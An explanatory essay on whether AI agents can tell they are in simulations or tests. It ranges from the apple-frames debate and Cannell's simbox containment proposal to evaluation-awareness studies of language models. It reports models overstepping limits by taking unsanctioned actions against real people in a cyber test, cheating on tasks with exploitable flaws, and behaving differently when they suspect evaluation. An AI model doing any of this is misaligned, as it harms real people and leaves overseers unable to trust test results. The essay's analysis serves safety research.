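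Two apples falling side by side would even seem to be evidence against Newton's law of gravity, because they don't visibly approach each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. To measure such a force between balls in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal points out that nobody does an experiment like that by accident.

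titotal grants that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. Two views of an apple that has turned slightly might be enough to infer that there are solid objects in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds little to the first 2,000.

The two writers disagree partly because titotal is answering a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps not as the leading hypothesis. This is plausible for an ideal reasoner, since one that goes through every short theory will eventually reach general relativity. titotal argues convincingly that the frames wouldn't provide good reason to believe the theory. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that the picture's existence is evidence too, since it suggests a world in which somebody makes cameras. But a hypothesis that includes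 the camera, its maker and their planet is much longer than the laws of physics alone, so it starts with a much lower weight.

titotal's post opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics. The programs that made them include neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. An agent in a simulator is in the same position as a reasoner studying those pictures. The rules it can discover are the simulator's, which may have little in common with the physics of the room where the computer stands.

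### What training extracts from the evidence

In Gigaflow, all movement happens in equal time steps, and every map is a distorted version of one of only eight originals. A short program that generates the world would explain both facts, so a perfect reasoner with all of Gigaflow's records might well suspect that somebody had written one, though it couldn't tell that this person worked at Apple.

The policy trained on those records doesn't reason this way. Training combines evidence from different maps only in the policy's weights, which it adjusts to increase reward. The idea that somebody made the maps wouldn't help a car reach its destination sooner, so training wouldn't reinforce it. The policy's inputs also don't include a map's origin. The policy is a small network that performs the same fixed calculation at every step, so it has no way to search through theories about its world.

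Other agents trained from scratch may learn more about their own training and deployment. AdA's tasks reward it for discovering hidden rules, so training strengthens its ability to make inferences. A more capable agent of this kind might apply that skill to its own situation without being rewarded for it, although working out a task's rules is still far from asking why the task has them.

### Worlds built to contain no outside knowledge

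If agents can learn only from what their world contains, designers could leave out all information about our world. Jake Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, proposed this in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox is a simulated world used as a sandbox for testing advanced agents. *Blog post review* (2022) explains that LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", the altruistic goal the agents are supposed to acquire.

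Cannell has two reasons for keeping the agents ignorant. The first is containment: he argues that an agent's training data completely limits what it can do, so an agent that grew up in a medieval village and knows nothing about computers can't hack its way out of one. The second is that ignorance makes the test more informative. An agent that believes its life is a test, with a reward afterwards, has a selfish reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals little about its values.

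The simulated worlds would therefore be historical or fantasy settings with little technology. Magic, including spells equivalent to nuclear weapons, would replace technology so that the designers could see how inventive the agents are and what they do with power. The agents would have roughly human bodies and believe themselves to be human. Their religions would either promise no rewards for altruism or judge people by arbitrary rules unrelated to it. Cannell wants to evaluate the architecture, meaning the agents' general design and how they learn, more than any individual agent. Once a design had done well, its developers would train a new agent outside the simulation, so the precaution would add about one training run.

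Cannell's plan could let outside knowledge leak into the simulation in several ways. He expects language models to help write the worlds and generate their inhabitants, and people to enter as avatars to guide the agents' early training. A villager generated from human text could easily mention computers or preach about a last judgement. Even without a leak, agents might come to see life as a test. Cannell remarks that if our own world is a simbox, it seems badly designed, because many human cultures have developed a belief in divine judgement, though he takes some comfort from Confucianism and Greek philosophy.

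An agent that knows only magic and village life also couldn't do useful work in our world. Cannell expects the useful work to come from a later agent, trained outside the simbox. But then the test results have to carry over to an agent that learned from very different data, and Cannell himself writes that future minds will differ mainly because of the worlds they grow up in. If he is right, one agent's kindness in a fantasy kingdom is weak evidence that another trained on the records of human civilisation will be kind. The new agent would also know about AI testing, which brings back the problem that the simbox was meant to avoid. Bad results would be more informative than good ones, because if a design produced cruel agents in many different worlds, developers would have a strong reason not to train it on anything else.

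### Agents that have read about AI testing

Developers of today's leading language models do the opposite of what Cannell proposed and begin by training on enormous amounts of human text. That text includes research papers on benchmarks, news about AI companies and accounts of earlier safety tests. A model can learn from it that developers test for deception before a release. Simulated tasks would be a poor source of such facts, since a model could complete a thousand programming exercises without learning who set them or why. Reinforcement learning can still teach a model to recognise artificial tasks, if doing so helps it earn reward.

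Hide-and-seek shows how much difference pretraining makes. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeats the game with one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained agent that receives images, reasons about what happened and revises its playbook. The agent soon learned to use tools about as well as the 2019 agents, which had needed tens of millions of episodes. It started with some knowledge that ramps are good for climbing, just as an agent that has read about simulators starts with the idea of one.

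Developers also tell their models directly about testing. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An agent could learn more about its deployment from memory files from earlier sessions.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and says the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

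### What a figure of 96% measures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), based on tests of models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

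In 96% of tests, the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. That doesn't mean it believed so, and even a firm belief wouldn't show that it can tell tests from real work. For that we also need to know how often it has the same thought during ordinary tasks, which the 96% figure doesn't cover. If the rate there were also 96%, the thought would be no guide to whether the model was in a test, whereas if it were 4%, the thought would be 24 times as common in tests.

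Anthropic's own figures for its models are lower, but they measure something else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests and found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, this figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

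A model can also correctly believe that it is in a test but misjudge what the test contains. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation.

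Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Experiments that vary what the model is told are more informative than counts of how often it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved well only when they suspected a test. Telling an agent that it was in an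 evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect on performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

A small experiment on newer models found a stronger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat and added a line to the prompt about a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. The added line mentions behaviour, so it hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence, which makes the result more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding than it first appears.

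Effects this large make better results in a newer model hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed the July incident, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test was responsible. peralice's other results are a reason to take test awareness seriously as an explanation. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw.
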